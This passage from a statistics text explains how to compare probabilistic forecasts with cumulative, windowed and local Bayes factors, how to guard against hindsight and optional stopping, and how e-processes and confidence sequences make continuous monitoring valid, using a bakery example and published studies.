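The slope of this expression at w = 0 is Σ(H_t − 1), which is positive exactly when the arithmetic mean of H_t is above 1. If the mean is above 1, adding a little of M1 to M2 would therefore have improved M2's forecasts. With factors of 4 and 1/4, an equal mixture beats both models by a factor of 1.56 over the two days. With nine factors of 0.1 and one of 20, M1 is a much worse forecaster than M2 on its own, but the best mixture still gives it a weight of 6 per cent and beats M2 by a factor of 1.30.

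### Averaged factors in an exchange-rate study

Triantafyllopoulos (2018), in *Multivariate stochastic volatility modelling using Wishart autoregressive processes*, suggests judging the arithmetic mean of the Bayes factors by limits such as those of Jeffreys. The study covers daily movements of the Canadian dollar, euro, yen, pound and Australian dollar against the US dollar from 1999 to 2009. It uses the data up to the end of 2001 to set starting values, then forecasts the remaining 2,008 days. The model lets the variances and correlations of the five currencies change over time, at a speed set by a discount factor. The study compares M1, which has a discount factor of 0.7, with models using six higher values.

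| Discount factor of M2 | Average H_t |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10.01 |
| 0.8 | 15.9 |
| 0.85 | 18.2 |
| 0.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.95 | 27.9 |
| 0.98 | 33.02 |

Jeffreys' scale is meant for the factor that multiplies the prior odds once all the data are in. Under Bayes' rule, that factor is the product, not the average. The scale therefore doesn't apply to the averages, although it would label the first five "strong" evidence for 0.7 and the last "very strong".

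The averages don't determine which model the product favours. If H_t had been 10.01 every day, the product would have about 2,000 digits and would favour M1. If H_t had been 18,113 on one day and 0.99 on each of the other 2,007, the average would still be 10.01, but the product would be about 1 in 32,000, which counts against M1. The second case is extreme, but these models could produce something like it. Their forecasts are Student t distributions, with 2.3 degrees of freedom at a discount factor of 0.7 and 49 at 0.98. The first has far heavier tails, so a few extreme days could produce enormous factors in its favour, and the record includes the 2008 financial crisis.

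The averages are modest evidence that the models with higher discount factors are not exactly right, which is different from evidence that 0.7 forecasts better. If the model with 0.75 were exactly right, the average would have an expected value of 1, so its chance of reaching 10.01 would be at most 1 in 10. For 0.98 and an average of 33.02, the limit is 1 in 33.

The formula for the daily factor is sound, and it includes the scale term missing from some of Triantafyllopoulos's other papers. The paper also writes out the likelihood as a product of one-step densities, but sets it aside in favour of a criterion that involves the volatilities directly. Dividing two of these likelihoods would have given the cumulative factor. (It would not have been an exact ratio of marginal likelihoods, because the forecasts plug in an estimate of one set of parameters.)

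The choice of 0.7 may still be right, since it did best on both of the study's other criteria. But 0.7 was the lowest value tried, and the model allows any value above 2/3, so one between 2/3 and 0.7 might have done better.

### The prior and the first few observations

The prior's influence on the forecasts tends to fade as a time series gets longer, and Triantafyllopoulos plays down the prior for that reason. But the cumulative factor also includes the early forecasts, and their effect on it doesn't fade.

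Suppose M1 has a fixed but unknown level, noise with a variance of 1 and a vague N(0, 100) prior for the level. The first observation is 0. Widening the prior to N(0, 10,000) lowers M1's density for that observation from 0.040 to 0.0040. It barely changes the second forecast, whose variance goes from 1.99 to 2.00, and it changes later forecasts even less. The cumulative Bayes factor therefore stays about ten times lower, so two analysts with almost identical posteriors and forecasts after the first observation could report Bayes factors that differ by a factor of ten.

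*Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) also warns that Bayes factors in general can depend strongly on the prior even when the posterior hardly does. This effect largely cancels if both models share the same unknowns and prior. It matters most when one model has extra parameters, because a vague prior on each of them adds a penalty.

*On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* explains the problem in another way, for data whose order doesn't matter. Leave-p-out cross-validation hides p observations, fits the model to the rest and scores its forecasts of the hidden ones. The log marginal likelihood is equivalent to doing this for every possible hidden set and every value of p, including cases where nearly all the data are hidden and the forecasts depend mostly on the prior.

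Whether the early penalty is fair depends on the question. If the prior expresses what a theory predicted, a poor first forecast is legitimate evidence against the theory. But many priors are vague only because the analyst had no better information. Someone choosing a model for next year's forecasts has little reason to care how well it forecast before it was fitted to any data.

The common remedy is to train both models on the first t_0 observations and start multiplying at t_0 + 1. *Achieving Shrinkage in a Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework* (2016) points out that the resulting score still has an exact Bayesian interpretation as the log marginal likelihood of the remaining data, with the posterior from the training sample as the prior. In the example above, leaving out just the first observation removes almost all of the tenfold difference.

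Researchers choose training periods of very different lengths. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, use predictive likelihoods to compare five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005. Their 2009 paper on mixtures, which covers the same years, fits each model to the previous 1,250 trading days, so even the first forecast it scores uses about five years of data. *Minnesota BART* (2025), which forecasts US economic series, sets aside 160 observations for training and scores the last 56, while Lavine and colleagues set aside only five observations.

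A longer training period weakens the influence of the prior but leaves less data for the comparison. The analyst's choice of length could also affect the result. Readers can easily check this on the plot of log B_t, because starting the count later only shifts the rest of the line up or down. The result for any other t_0 is the height of the line at the end minus its height at t_0.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

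A bakery that orders flour a week in advance needs to know which model forecasts best at that distance. For forecasts k steps ahead, the log predictive density ratio adds up

log[p(y_{t+k} | D_t, M1) / p(y_{t+k} | D_t, M2)]

over the times t at which the models made their forecasts. *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2017) uses this measure to compare a method for combining forecasts with the individual forecasts that go into it. *Predicting COVID-19 hospitalisation using a mixture of Bayesian predictive syntheses* (2023) reports the ratio for each date separately. Both put the new method in the denominator, so negative values favour it.

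When k is 1, the sum is the log of the cumulative Bayes factor. For larger k it isn't the log of any Bayes factor, because the forecast densities no longer multiply to give a joint density. With k = 2, the forecast for day 3 uses the data up to day 1, and the forecast for day 4 uses the data up to day 2. The joint density of days 3 and 4 would require a forecast for day 4 that also used day 3. This is one form of the difficulty Dawid acknowledged with forecasts more than one step ahead.

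Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, propose a measure that is a Bayes factor at any distance. Suppose the training period ends at t_0 and s more observations have arrived. Their factor is

B(k, s) = [p(y_{t_0+s+k} | D_{t_0+s}, M1) / p(y_{t_0+s+k} | D_{t_0+s}, M2)] × H_{t_0+1} × … × H_{t_0+s}.

The part in brackets compares the models' latest k-step forecasts. The remaining product, which Pajor and colleagues call the updating effect, is the ordinary cumulative Bayes factor since the end of training. Together they give the Bayes factor for the s new observations and one more k steps later, skipping those in between. Pajor and colleagues then average the logarithm of B(k, s) over all values of s.

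The two parts can disagree. In one of their invented examples, four k-step comparisons give factors of 0.1, 0.01, 1,000 and 10, and every one-step factor is 0.1. In logs to base 10, the k-step part averages 0.25 and the updating effect averages −1.5, so M1 is better k steps ahead but M2 wins overall. (Their text takes the 0.25 as favouring M2, but a positive value favours M1.)

They tested the measure on simulated data, where they knew which model was true. In one simulation, a rival forecast better than the true model at five to eight steps ahead, and in the other, a rival did so at four to six. The margins were tiny, at most about 2 per cent in density per forecast, and could easily be chance. The combined measure picked the true model at every forecast distance in both simulations.

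They then compared 17 models of US unemployment, inflation and interest rates, scoring forecasts for the 56 quarters from 2002 to 2015. Two of the models illustrate the results. One has heavy-tailed shocks and variances that respond to recent errors, and the other has a single hidden factor that raises or lowers all the variances together.

| Rank among 17 models | Heavy-tailed shocks | Hidden volatility factor |
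|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead, forecasts only | 1 | 11 |
| Eight quarters ahead, forecasts only | 8 | 1 |
| One quarter ahead, combined measure | 1 | 11 |
| Eight quarters ahead, combined measure | 1 | 11 |

At eight quarters, the hidden-factor model gave a higher density than the heavy-tailed model in 33 of 49 forecasts, but the combined measure favoured the heavy-tailed model by a factor of 486 on average. The correlation between the rankings of all 17 models at one and eight quarters was 0.44 on the forecasts alone and 0.995 on the combined measure.

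Much of that stability comes from how the measure is calculated. The k-step part is an average over forecasts, so it doesn't grow with the length of the record. The updating effect does grow, because it is an average of running totals in which the first one-step factor after training enters every later total and the last enters only one. With 48 updates, the updating effect should be roughly 24 times the average one-step log factor. For the weakest US model, a random walk, this gives a predicted deficit of 13.4 against the best model, compared with the reported 13.0. In a record of this length, the combined measure therefore mostly reflects one-step forecasts, whatever k the analyst chooses.

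The k-step part is therefore more relevant to someone who needs forecasts two years ahead, even though it has no exact Bayesian meaning. It still needs caution, because consecutive eight-quarter forecasts share seven quarters of the same shocks, so the 49 forecasts cover only seven separate two-year periods. The Polish data, with 30 quarters for scoring, showed a similar pattern. One model was best up to three quarters ahead and the hidden-factor model was best from four to eight, but the combined measure ranked the first model top at every distance.

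## How does monitoring as data arrive differ from comparing models on a complete sample?

In their work on price gaps, Triantafyllopoulos and Montana distinguish two uses of the same one-step factors. An analyst can monitor the two models by comparing each H_t with 1 as it arrives, or wait for the whole set of values and describe it, for example by its mean.

| | Monitoring as data arrive | Comparing on a complete sample |
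|---|---|---|
| Question | Which model should we trust for the next forecast? | Which model forecast this record better? |
| Data allowed | Only what was known before each forecast | The whole record, though each density still uses only earlier observations |
| Old evidence | Often dropped or given less weight | Counts in full |
| Action | Keep, adjust or replace the model before the next forecast | Choose a model, or report the result, at the end |

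### A change that the full record hides

Suppose the first 60 observations come from M1's forecast, N(0, 1), and the next 20 from M2's, N(0, 4). In the bakery, average demand stays the same, but its standard deviation doubles from 10 loaves to 20 after day 60. The log factor averages 0.318 per step before the change and −0.807 after it.

| Observations | Expected log factor | Equivalent Bayes factor |
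|---|---|---|
| 1 to 60 | +19.1 | 195 million to 1 for M1 |
| 61 to 80 | −16.1 | 10 million to 1 for M2 |
| 1 to 80 | +3.0 | 19 to 1 for M1 |

A baker who started with even odds and multiplied them by the Bayes factor for the full record would now give M1 a probability of 95 per cent. Under M1, the chance of missing tomorrow's demand by more than 20 loaves is 5 per cent, but the true chance is now 32 per cent.

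If demand stays this variable, the expected total will turn against M1 about 24 days after the change. The delay grows with M1's past success. Had the change come after 600 days instead of 60, it would have been about 237 days. (These figures are averages. In any one record of 60 and 20 steps, the full-record factor favours M1 about 64 per cent of the time, while the factor for the last 20 steps favours M2 about 98 per cent of the time.)

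The full-record factor correctly shows that M1 forecast the 80 days better as a whole. If the baker knew that one of the two models had produced every observation, this factor would also be the best guide to day 81, and ignoring the early data would waste evidence. Forgetting is justified only if the baker believes that the better model can change. West (2019), in *Bayesian forecasting of multivariate time series*, points out that the posterior probabilities of a fixed set of models eventually concentrate on one of them as a record grows, even though people use dynamic models because they expect change.

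In a simpler case from Oakley, who follows West and Harrison's textbook, ten forecasts in a row each give a factor of 2 in favour of M1, so the cumulative factor is 1,024. Even if the eleventh observation is far out in the tail of M1's forecast, the total will still favour M1 unless the new factor is below 1/1,024. In the recurring example, an error of 4 gives a factor of about 1/200, so the total would still favour M1 by about 5 to 1, although the probability of an error at least that large was only 1 in 16,000 under M1.

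### Why the better model can change

Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the presence of instabilities*, reviews many cases from economics in which conditions changed. The indicators that would have helped predict the 2007–2009 recession differed from those that help in normal times, and some trading rules stopped working soon after researchers published them. The US Federal Reserve and professional forecasters in a survey both predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and then too much for two decades after 1980, so their errors would partly cancel in an average over the whole period.

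Rossi also shows that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in how well it forecasts. She therefore advises testing the forecasts instead of looking for breaks in the parameters.

The better model can also change because one model takes longer to learn. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) used two models to predict each character of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. M1 used only the previous character, and M2 used the previous two. M2 had many more probabilities to learn, so M1 forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits, where each bit doubles the Bayes factor in its favour. M2 forecast better after that, but the Bayes factor on the full record continued to favour M1 until about character 310,000, so an analyst who relied on it would have used the worse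 forecaster for about 210,000 characters.

Van Erven and colleagues acknowledge that both models in this experiment are crude, but the pattern can arise whenever a simple model is compared with one that has more to learn.

### Windowed Bayes factors

A simple way to forget old evidence is to multiply only the k most recent factors:

H_t(k) = H_t × H_{t−1} × … × H_{t−k+1}.

The windowed Bayes factor at time t is the product of the k most recent one-step Bayes factors. It equals the one-step factor when k = 1 and the cumulative factor when k = t. To update it, the analyst multiplies by the newest one-step factor and divides by the one that has just left the window.

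A window can reveal a slow decline that no single factor would. Ten factors of 0.7 are each unremarkable, but their product is 0.028. Oakley treats a low one-step factor as a sign of either an outlier or the start of a change, and a low H_t(k) for a larger k as a sign that a change may have begun k − 1 steps ago.

Choosing k means trading off reliability against speed, as the table shows for the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4). The last column gives the number of observations needed after a switch from M1 to M2 for the expected log of H_t(k) to fall below zero.

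| Window k | Favours M2 when M1 is right | Favours M1 when M2 is right | Delay after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 3 |
| 20 | 1% | 2% | 6 |

The right window length also depends on how different the models are. Suppose two bakery forecasts have the same centre but variances of 70 and 90. If the wider forecast is right, a window would need about 550 days to favour the narrower one only 2 per cent of the time. The baker could miss a change that lasted a few months. Triantafyllopoulos and Montana describe a similar problem when choosing how much price history to use for fitting a model. A short history can give biased estimates, while a long one may include market events that make the model's assumptions false.

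An analyst can also let old evidence fade gradually. Triantafyllopoulos describes monitoring the log factors with a modified version of a chart that tracks an exponentially weighted average. In its ordinary form, the chart updates the average z by the rule

z_t = λ log H_t + (1 − λ) z_{t−1}.

With λ = 0.1, a log factor from 20 steps ago has 12 per cent of the weight of the newest one. This gradual decline avoids the sudden jump that occurs when an extreme factor drops out of a window, but the analyst still has to choose λ. The local Bayes factor instead searches over every window length for the strongest recent evidence against M1. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) uses both windowed and local factors to monitor network traffic counts, and treats support for the model in use as a signal of "business as usual".

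### Hidden hindsight

A comparison can use a window without being sequential. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, propose one test of how two models' relative performance changed over a past record and another for monitoring it in real time. In their two simulated examples, the historical test showed that one model was better at the start and the other at the end. In one example, a single figure for the whole sample suggested a tie, and in the second it favoured the model that was better at the start.

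The historical method averages the difference in log density over a moving window, much like the log of H_t(k) divided by k. But each window is centred on the date being assessed, so half of it comes after that date. One version also scores both models on the same observations used to fit them. This is reasonable for historical analysis, but a forecaster could not have calculated the same averages at the time.

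Hindsight is harder to spot when it comes from a model's settings. Analysts often choose discount factors by maximising the likelihood of the whole record, as *Dynamic generalized linear models for non-Gaussian time series forecasting* suggests. If they then use those values to calculate H_t from the beginning, every forecast depends on later data. The notation can hide this because West counts discount factors as part of D_{t−1}, the information available before the forecast, but a value chosen at the end of the record wasn't available then.

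Triantafyllopoulos and Montana studied the share prices of Exxon Mobil and Southwest Airlines with a model that tracks whether the gap between the two prices tends to return to a usual level. The model indicates that this tendency disappeared after 8 November 2004. Three standard tests found no significant sign of the tendency in the full data from 1980 to 2008, but two of them did find it when the researchers restricted the tests to the period before the apparent change.

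These again suggest that a full record can hide a change, although they are not Bayes factors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because the cut-off date came from the same data. The model's two discount factors and two other settings were also chosen by maximising the likelihood of past prices, so a trader in 1990 could not have run this version of the monitor. Triantafyllopoulos and Montana leave it to future work to develop discount factors that adjust automatically as data arrive.

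Picking the best of n settings after seeing all the data can make the cumulative Bayes factor at most n times larger than starting with equal weights on all n settings and updating them by Bayes' rule. The weighted forecasts give the whole record a density equal to the average of the n densities, and the largest of n positive numbers is at most n times their average. The limit is 10 for ten values of one discount factor. It rises to 10,000 for ten values of each of four tuning parameters, although the actual gain is usually much smaller because similar settings give similar forecasts.

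Data revisions cause a related problem, because statistical agencies often correct figures for output and inflation after first publishing them. A model fitted to today's figures for 2007 uses information that nobody had in 2007. The analyst also has to decide which version of the outcome to score forecasts against. For inflation, Rossi uses the second revision. A revised figure may be more accurate, but waiting for it delays H_t, so someone who needs a quick warning may have to use the first figure.

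### How to run an honest comparison

The following procedure keeps later information out of the factors:

1. Before scoring any forecasts, write down both models, their priors, the window length and the version of the outcome that will count.
2. Choose the discount factors on a training period and then freeze them. Alternatively, choose them again before each forecast using only earlier data, or average over several values as the honest rival does.
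3. At each step, give both models the data as they stood on that date, and save the two forecast densities before the outcome arrives.
4. Calculate H_t from the saved densities, and do not recalculate it if a model later changes.
5. If a model does change, record the date and keep its earlier factors.

An analyst can also replay an old record this way, hiding the later data at each step. This removes hindsight from the calculations but not from the choice of models, since the analyst may have picked a model because it is known to cope with a particular crisis. Rossi cautions that even tests on data held back from the fitting are open to data mining. If someone replays the record with 50 models and reports only the best, the selection relies on hindsight even if each forecast used only earlier data. Forecasting data that don't exist yet protects better against this, as long as the analyst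 reports every forecast.

### Where the two uses agree

If both models are fixed in advance and the analyst forgets nothing, the running product of the factors ends at the complete-sample Bayes factor. In the change example, a baker who updated the total every day and an analyst who calculated it once on day 80 would get the same number. (Whether the baker can stop as soon as the total looks convincing is a separate question.)

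One pass through the data can therefore serve both purposes, as it does in the particle method of Carvalho and colleagues.

Monitoring can differ from comparison once the analyst acts on a warning, because later factors then describe an adjusted model. In Oakley's scheme for patients' urine output, the program responds to an alarm by increasing the model's uncertainty about its hidden coefficients, so that the model adapts faster, and by resetting the monitor to neutral. If the analyst fixed the rule for adjustments in advance, the model and the rule together form a single forecasting system, and the product of all its factors, including those from before the reset, still compares that system with M2 over the whole record. If the analyst improvised the adjustments, the product measures how well the analyst and the model forecast together and can't show how well the model would have done alone.

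## Can one check after every observation without being misled?

A baker who updates the cumulative Bayes factor every evening can stop on any day. Suppose M2 is the right model but the baker wants to show that M1 is. The baker could wait until the factor looks like convincing evidence for M1, then stop and report it. This seldom works if both models issue complete forecast densities, and a short proof gives an upper bound on how often it can.

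### Why waiting seldom helps

Let B_t be the cumulative Bayes factor after t observations, with B_0 = 1, and suppose that M2 is true. Each new factor then has an expected value of 1 whatever has happened so far, so

E(B_t | D_{t-1}, M2) = B_{t-1} × E(H_t | D_{t-1}, M2) = B_{t-1}.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. A gambler with a deadline can't make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to leave, as long as the choice depends only on what has happened so far.

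Now let the baker stop as soon as B_t reaches 20, or on day T if it hasn't done so by then. The expected final value is still 1. Write P for the chance of reaching 20 by day T. Those records end at 20 or more and the others end at 0 or more, so

1 ≥ 20 × P.

P is therefore at most 5 per cent. This limit doesn't depend on the deadline T, so it holds however long the baker is willing to wait. It is a case of Ville's inequality, from 1939. If a martingale starts at 1 and can't go below 0, its chance of ever reaching a value c is at most 1/c. Swapping the models gives the matching result for a monitor. If M1 is true, the chance that B_t ever falls to 1/20 is at most 5 per cent.

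For the forecasts N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), the Bayes factor has about a 4 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 when M2 is true, and about a 1.5 per cent chance of ever falling to 1/20 when M1 is true. Both chances are below the limit because the factor usually jumps past the boundary. The second is smaller because the factor falls in larger steps than it rises, so it overshoots further.

Low boundaries give much less protection. A factor of 3 counts as "positive" evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale, but when M2 is true, the factor in this example reaches 3 in M1's favour about a quarter of the time.

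The limit also covers someone who waits until the end and reports the highest value that B_t ever reached. But the prior odds should be multiplied by the current value of B_t, which uses all the data, not by an earlier peak such as 20.

### Repeated significance tests

An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level limits the false alarm rate to 5 per cent at a single date, which the analyst must fix in advance. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters of a yes-or-no event and applied a t-test to the difference in their scores. A researcher who tested after 150, 300, 450 and 600 observations and stopped at the first significant result would have wrongly declared one forecaster better in 12 per cent of the simulations. With unlimited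 looks, the standard test of a mean is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

The baker can use 1/B_t as a p-value against M2 that stays valid after any number of checks. A Bayes factor of 20 in favour of M1 gives a p-value of 0.05, whatever the reason for stopping.

### The dispute over optional stopping

Psychologists use "optional stopping" to mean looking at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. In 2014 Jeffrey Rouder argued that it is no problem for Bayesians and supported the claim with simulations, which *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) repeats. One of them tests whether the mean of normal data is exactly 0 or comes from an N(0, 1) prior. It generates 20,000 experiments of 10 observations each under each hypothesis and sorts them by their posterior odds. Among experiments with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the second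 hypothesis, about 3.5 times as many should have come from the second as from the first, and they did. Rouder then let each experiment run until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. The odds matched the true proportions just as well.

Whether the baker stops on a given day depends only on the data, so the stopping rule affects the probability of a record in the same way under both models and cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the baker simulates 1,000 records from each model in the recurring example and stops each one when B_t reaches 20. All 1,000 records from M1 reach 20, after about ten observations on average, but only about 38 of the records from M2 do. The odds that a record which reached 20 came from M1 are therefore about 26 to 1, which agrees with the final Bayes factors of between 20 and 40. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018)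 proves the result in a general setting.

Rouder's position is most attractive when nobody knows why data collection ended. Two bakers may have identical 80-day records, one because she planned to stop then and the other because he liked the result on day 80. The Bayes factor is the same for both, and it would be odd if the same forecasts and outcomes favoured different models.

De Heide and Grünwald accept the mathematics but think it guarantees less than it seems to. The odds are right on average over the prior, and Rouder's simulations drew each true mean from the same prior that the analysis used. Suppose instead that the true mean under the second hypothesis were always 0.1. Among experiments with 10 observations and reported odds of 3.5 to 1 in favor of that hypothesis, only about 1.2 times as many would come from it as from the other. This mismatch can arise without optional stopping,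 but its size depends on the stopping rule, because the rule determines which sample sizes occur among experiments that report the same odds.

Their objection matters because most analysts choose a prior by convention and wouldn't bet on it. Some conventional priors depend on the plan for collecting data. A common prior for an unknown proportion, also due to Jeffreys, takes one form if the baker planned to record a fixed number of days and another if the baker planned to stop after a fixed number of sell-outs. A baker with no plan therefore has no definite prior or Bayes factor. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only people whose priors adequately express their beliefs can fully ignore the stopping rule. They make an exception for certain parameters that both models share, such as an unknown noise variance with its standard prior. The paper was published in 2020 under a milder title, *Why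 optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*.

For forecasts, the answer depends largely on where the densities come from. If two outside sources issue complete densities, Rouder's argument applies in full because the comparison needs no further prior. De Heide and Grünwald's objection applies if the early forecasts rest on a prior chosen for convenience, although a training period weakens the objection.

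### What the guarantee needs

Ville's limit of 5 per cent holds only if M2's densities are the true probabilities at every step. The densities must also be issued before the observations they predict. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) shows that a product of such densities keeps the guarantee, whereas choosing the best-fitting densities from the complete record generally loses it.

A model with an unknown parameter meets the requirement only if its prior correctly describes where the parameter comes from. Suppose the noise variance is 1, M1 fixes the level at 0, and M2 gives the level a vague N(0, 100) prior. If the true level is 0.1 (one loaf, in the bakery's units), M1 is wrong and M2 allows for the truth. But after 50 observations, there is still an 80 per cent chance that the cumulative factor is above 20 in favour of M1. The 5 per cent limit holds on average over levels drawn from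 M2's prior, and most of those are much further from 0. (The factor isn't wrong about the forecasts, since M1 really did forecast those 50 observations better.)

The limit can also fail when neither model is true. Suppose M1 forecasts N(202, 100) and M2 forecasts N(198, 100), but demand follows N(200, 100). The models are equally good, so the log factor for each observation averages zero, and the running total eventually crosses every boundary. Someone who checks after every observation for a year has about a two-in-three chance of seeing a factor of 20 in favour of M1, and the same chance of seeing one in favour of M2.

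Real demand never follows a model exactly. Several researchers have therefore looked for comparisons that stay valid without assuming that either forecaster is right.

### Testing whether one forecaster is ever better

Henzi and Ziegel compare probabilities for yes-or-no events, such as rain or a sell-out. Their method works with many scores, including the Brier score, which charges each forecaster the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let M2 be an established forecaster and M1 a challenger. The hypothesis under test is that M2's expected penalty is never higher than M1's at any step, given what people knew at the time. After each outcome the analyst calculates

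E_t = 1 + λ_t × (M2's penalty − M1's penalty) / (the most that M1 could have lost by).

The analyst chooses λ_t, between 0 and 1, before seeing the outcome. It works like the share of money a gambler stakes on M1. The fraction is never below −1, so E_t can't be negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected difference in penalties is at most 0, so the expected value of E_t is at most 1.

The running product of these values is an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. Unlike a martingale, the product may fall on average, but Ville's inequality still applies. When M2 is fully specified, the cumulative Bayes factor is an e-process for the hypothesis that M2 is true.

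Suppose M2 gives a 50 per cent chance of selling out and M1 gives 70 per cent. Their expected Brier penalties are equal if the true chance is 60 per cent, and M2's is lower if the true chance is below that.

| | Sells out | Doesn't sell out | Average if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step Bayes factor | 0.7/0.5 = 1.40 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.60 | 1.08 |
| E_t with λ_t = 0.25 | 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 | 1.00 |

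The Bayes factor compares M1's forecast with M2's forecast of 50 per cent. E_t compares it with 60 per cent, the chance most favourable to M1 that is still consistent with the hypothesis. The evidence therefore grows more slowly, but M2's forecast no longer has to be correct.

A test that allows checking after every observation has lower power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real difference. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the t-test generally detected real differences more often than the e-process did. The analyst also has to choose the stakes. A poor choice doesn't create false alarms, but it can make real differences harder to detect. In one simulation, stakes that treated M1's probabilities as exactly right did clearly worse than stakes based on probabilities between the two forecasts.

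### Testing which forecaster is better on average

Rejecting Henzi and Ziegel's hypothesis shows only that M1 was better at some step. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. With enough data, a powerful test would reject the hypothesis that the rival is never worse, which could lead people to prefer the forecaster who is worse overall.

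They test the average difference instead. Let d_i be M1's score minus M2's at step i, with the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, and let V_t be the sum of the squared gaps between each d_i and the average of the earlier differences. For any λ from 0 up to (but not including) 1/2, the e-process is

E_t = exp{λ(d_1 + … + d_t) − ψ(λ)V_t}, where ψ(λ) = [−log(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4.

The first term measures M1's lead. The second is a penalty for how erratic the differences have been, so E_t grows only if the lead grows faster than the penalty. Choe and Ramdas average E_t over many values of λ so that the analyst doesn't have to pick one.

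The methods differ in what they assume and in what a high value shows:

| Method | Hypothesis under test | What strong evidence against it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative Bayes factor | M2's densities are the true probabilities | M2 is not exactly right |
| Henzi and Ziegel | M2 is never worse at any step | M1 was better at least once |
| Choe and Ramdas | M2 is never worse on average up to any date | M1 was better on average up to some date |

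Both pairs of researchers compared methods for correcting rain forecasts at four European airports. For one-day-ahead forecasts in Frankfurt, there was strong evidence that one method had beaten a simpler version of another at some point, but not that it had been better on average.

Choe and Ramdas also calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals for the average difference up to each date. A 95 per cent confidence sequence has at least a 95 per cent chance that all its intervals are correct. An ordinary 95 per cent interval is that reliable only at a single date chosen in advance. In a simulation with 10,000 outcomes and several sudden changes, the chance that an ordinary interval had been wrong at least once rose far above 5 per cent, while the intervals in the confidence sequence were never wrong.

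This protection makes the intervals wider. For differences with a known variance of 1, one standard formula gives an interval about 1.55 times as wide as the ordinary one, even at the date the analyst tuned it for. Matching the ordinary interval's precision would take about 2.4 times as many observations.

### Baseball forecasts

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared win probabilities from the statistical forecasting website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from online sports bettors' closing odds before each game, as reported by Vegas-Odds.com.

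The betting odds did slightly better. The 95 per cent interval for FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score minus that of the odds was −0.00265 to −0.00062, and the e-process against the hypothesis that FiveThirtyEight was at least as good reached 2,979. If that hypothesis were true, the chance of the e-process ever reaching 2,979 would be at most 1 in 2,979, by Ville's inequality. After about the 10,000th game, the interval was below zero most of the time.

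The evidence is strong, but the difference is tiny. FiveThirtyEight trailed the betting odds by about 0.0016, while a forecaster who gave both teams a 50 per cent chance in every game trailed them by about 0.009. FiveThirtyEight therefore achieved roughly four-fifths of the odds' improvement over the 50 per cent forecasts.

FiveThirtyEight's file covers games back to 1871, so the website must have calculated many of its forecasts after the games were played. If some of those games were in the study, any hindsight would probably have helped FiveThirtyEight, which would make the result in favor of the betting odds more convincing. However, the result applies only to the past. Choe and Ramdas stress that predicting which forecaster will do better next season requires assuming that the future will resemble the past, and their method makes no such assumption.

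### Why the log score needs extra care

Both methods rely on limits to how much a forecaster can gain or lose in one step. The Brier score has such limits but the log score doesn't, because a forecast can give an outcome a density arbitrarily close to zero. In the recurring example, a single error of 43 would cancel the gain from 1,000 perfect forecasts. Without a model of the data, a record of any length can't rule out such an error in the next forecast.

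M1's gain per step is limited to 0.69 in this example. The e-process for average scores needs a limit in only one direction, so it can still provide valid evidence that M1 is worse than M2, but not that M1 is better. This may be enough for a monitor that only has to warn of a failing model.

Choe and Ramdas discuss three other remedies:

- Replace any probability below a small floor, such as 1 per cent, with the floor. The guarantee then holds, but the score is no longer proper, so forecasters may gain by misreporting their beliefs.
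- For yes-or-no events, use the Winkler score. It divides the difference in log scores by the difference that would have occurred under the outcome more favourable to the first forecaster. The result can't exceed 1, which again allows conclusions in one direction. By this measure, too, FiveThirtyEight did worse than the betting odds.
- Use an approximate confidence sequence that becomes accurate as the record grows. It allows unlimited scores but rules out very heavy tails, and it offers no exact guarantee in a short record.

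Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, use a statistic that can be based on various scores. With the log score, it is the cumulative Bayes factor raised to a power ω, usually below 1 to make it more cautious. Suppose again that M1 forecasts N(202, 100) and M2 forecasts N(198, 100), but demand follows N(199, 100), so M2 is the better forecaster. The expected value of H_t is 1.04, which is too high for a valid e-process, but the expected value of its square root is exactly 1, so the square root of B_t is valid. The baker would then have to wait for a Bayes factor of 400 to get the protection that 20 gives when M2 is true.

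The largest safe power depends on the true process, which the analyst doesn't know. Frazier and Poskitt suggest trying several powers on the training data and taking similar behaviour as a sign that none of them is too high. In their simulations, they average the results for powers of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Comparing powers on the training data could easily miss the problem in the bakery, where rare, very large values push up the expected value of B_t while a typical record drifts down.

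### Forecasts further ahead

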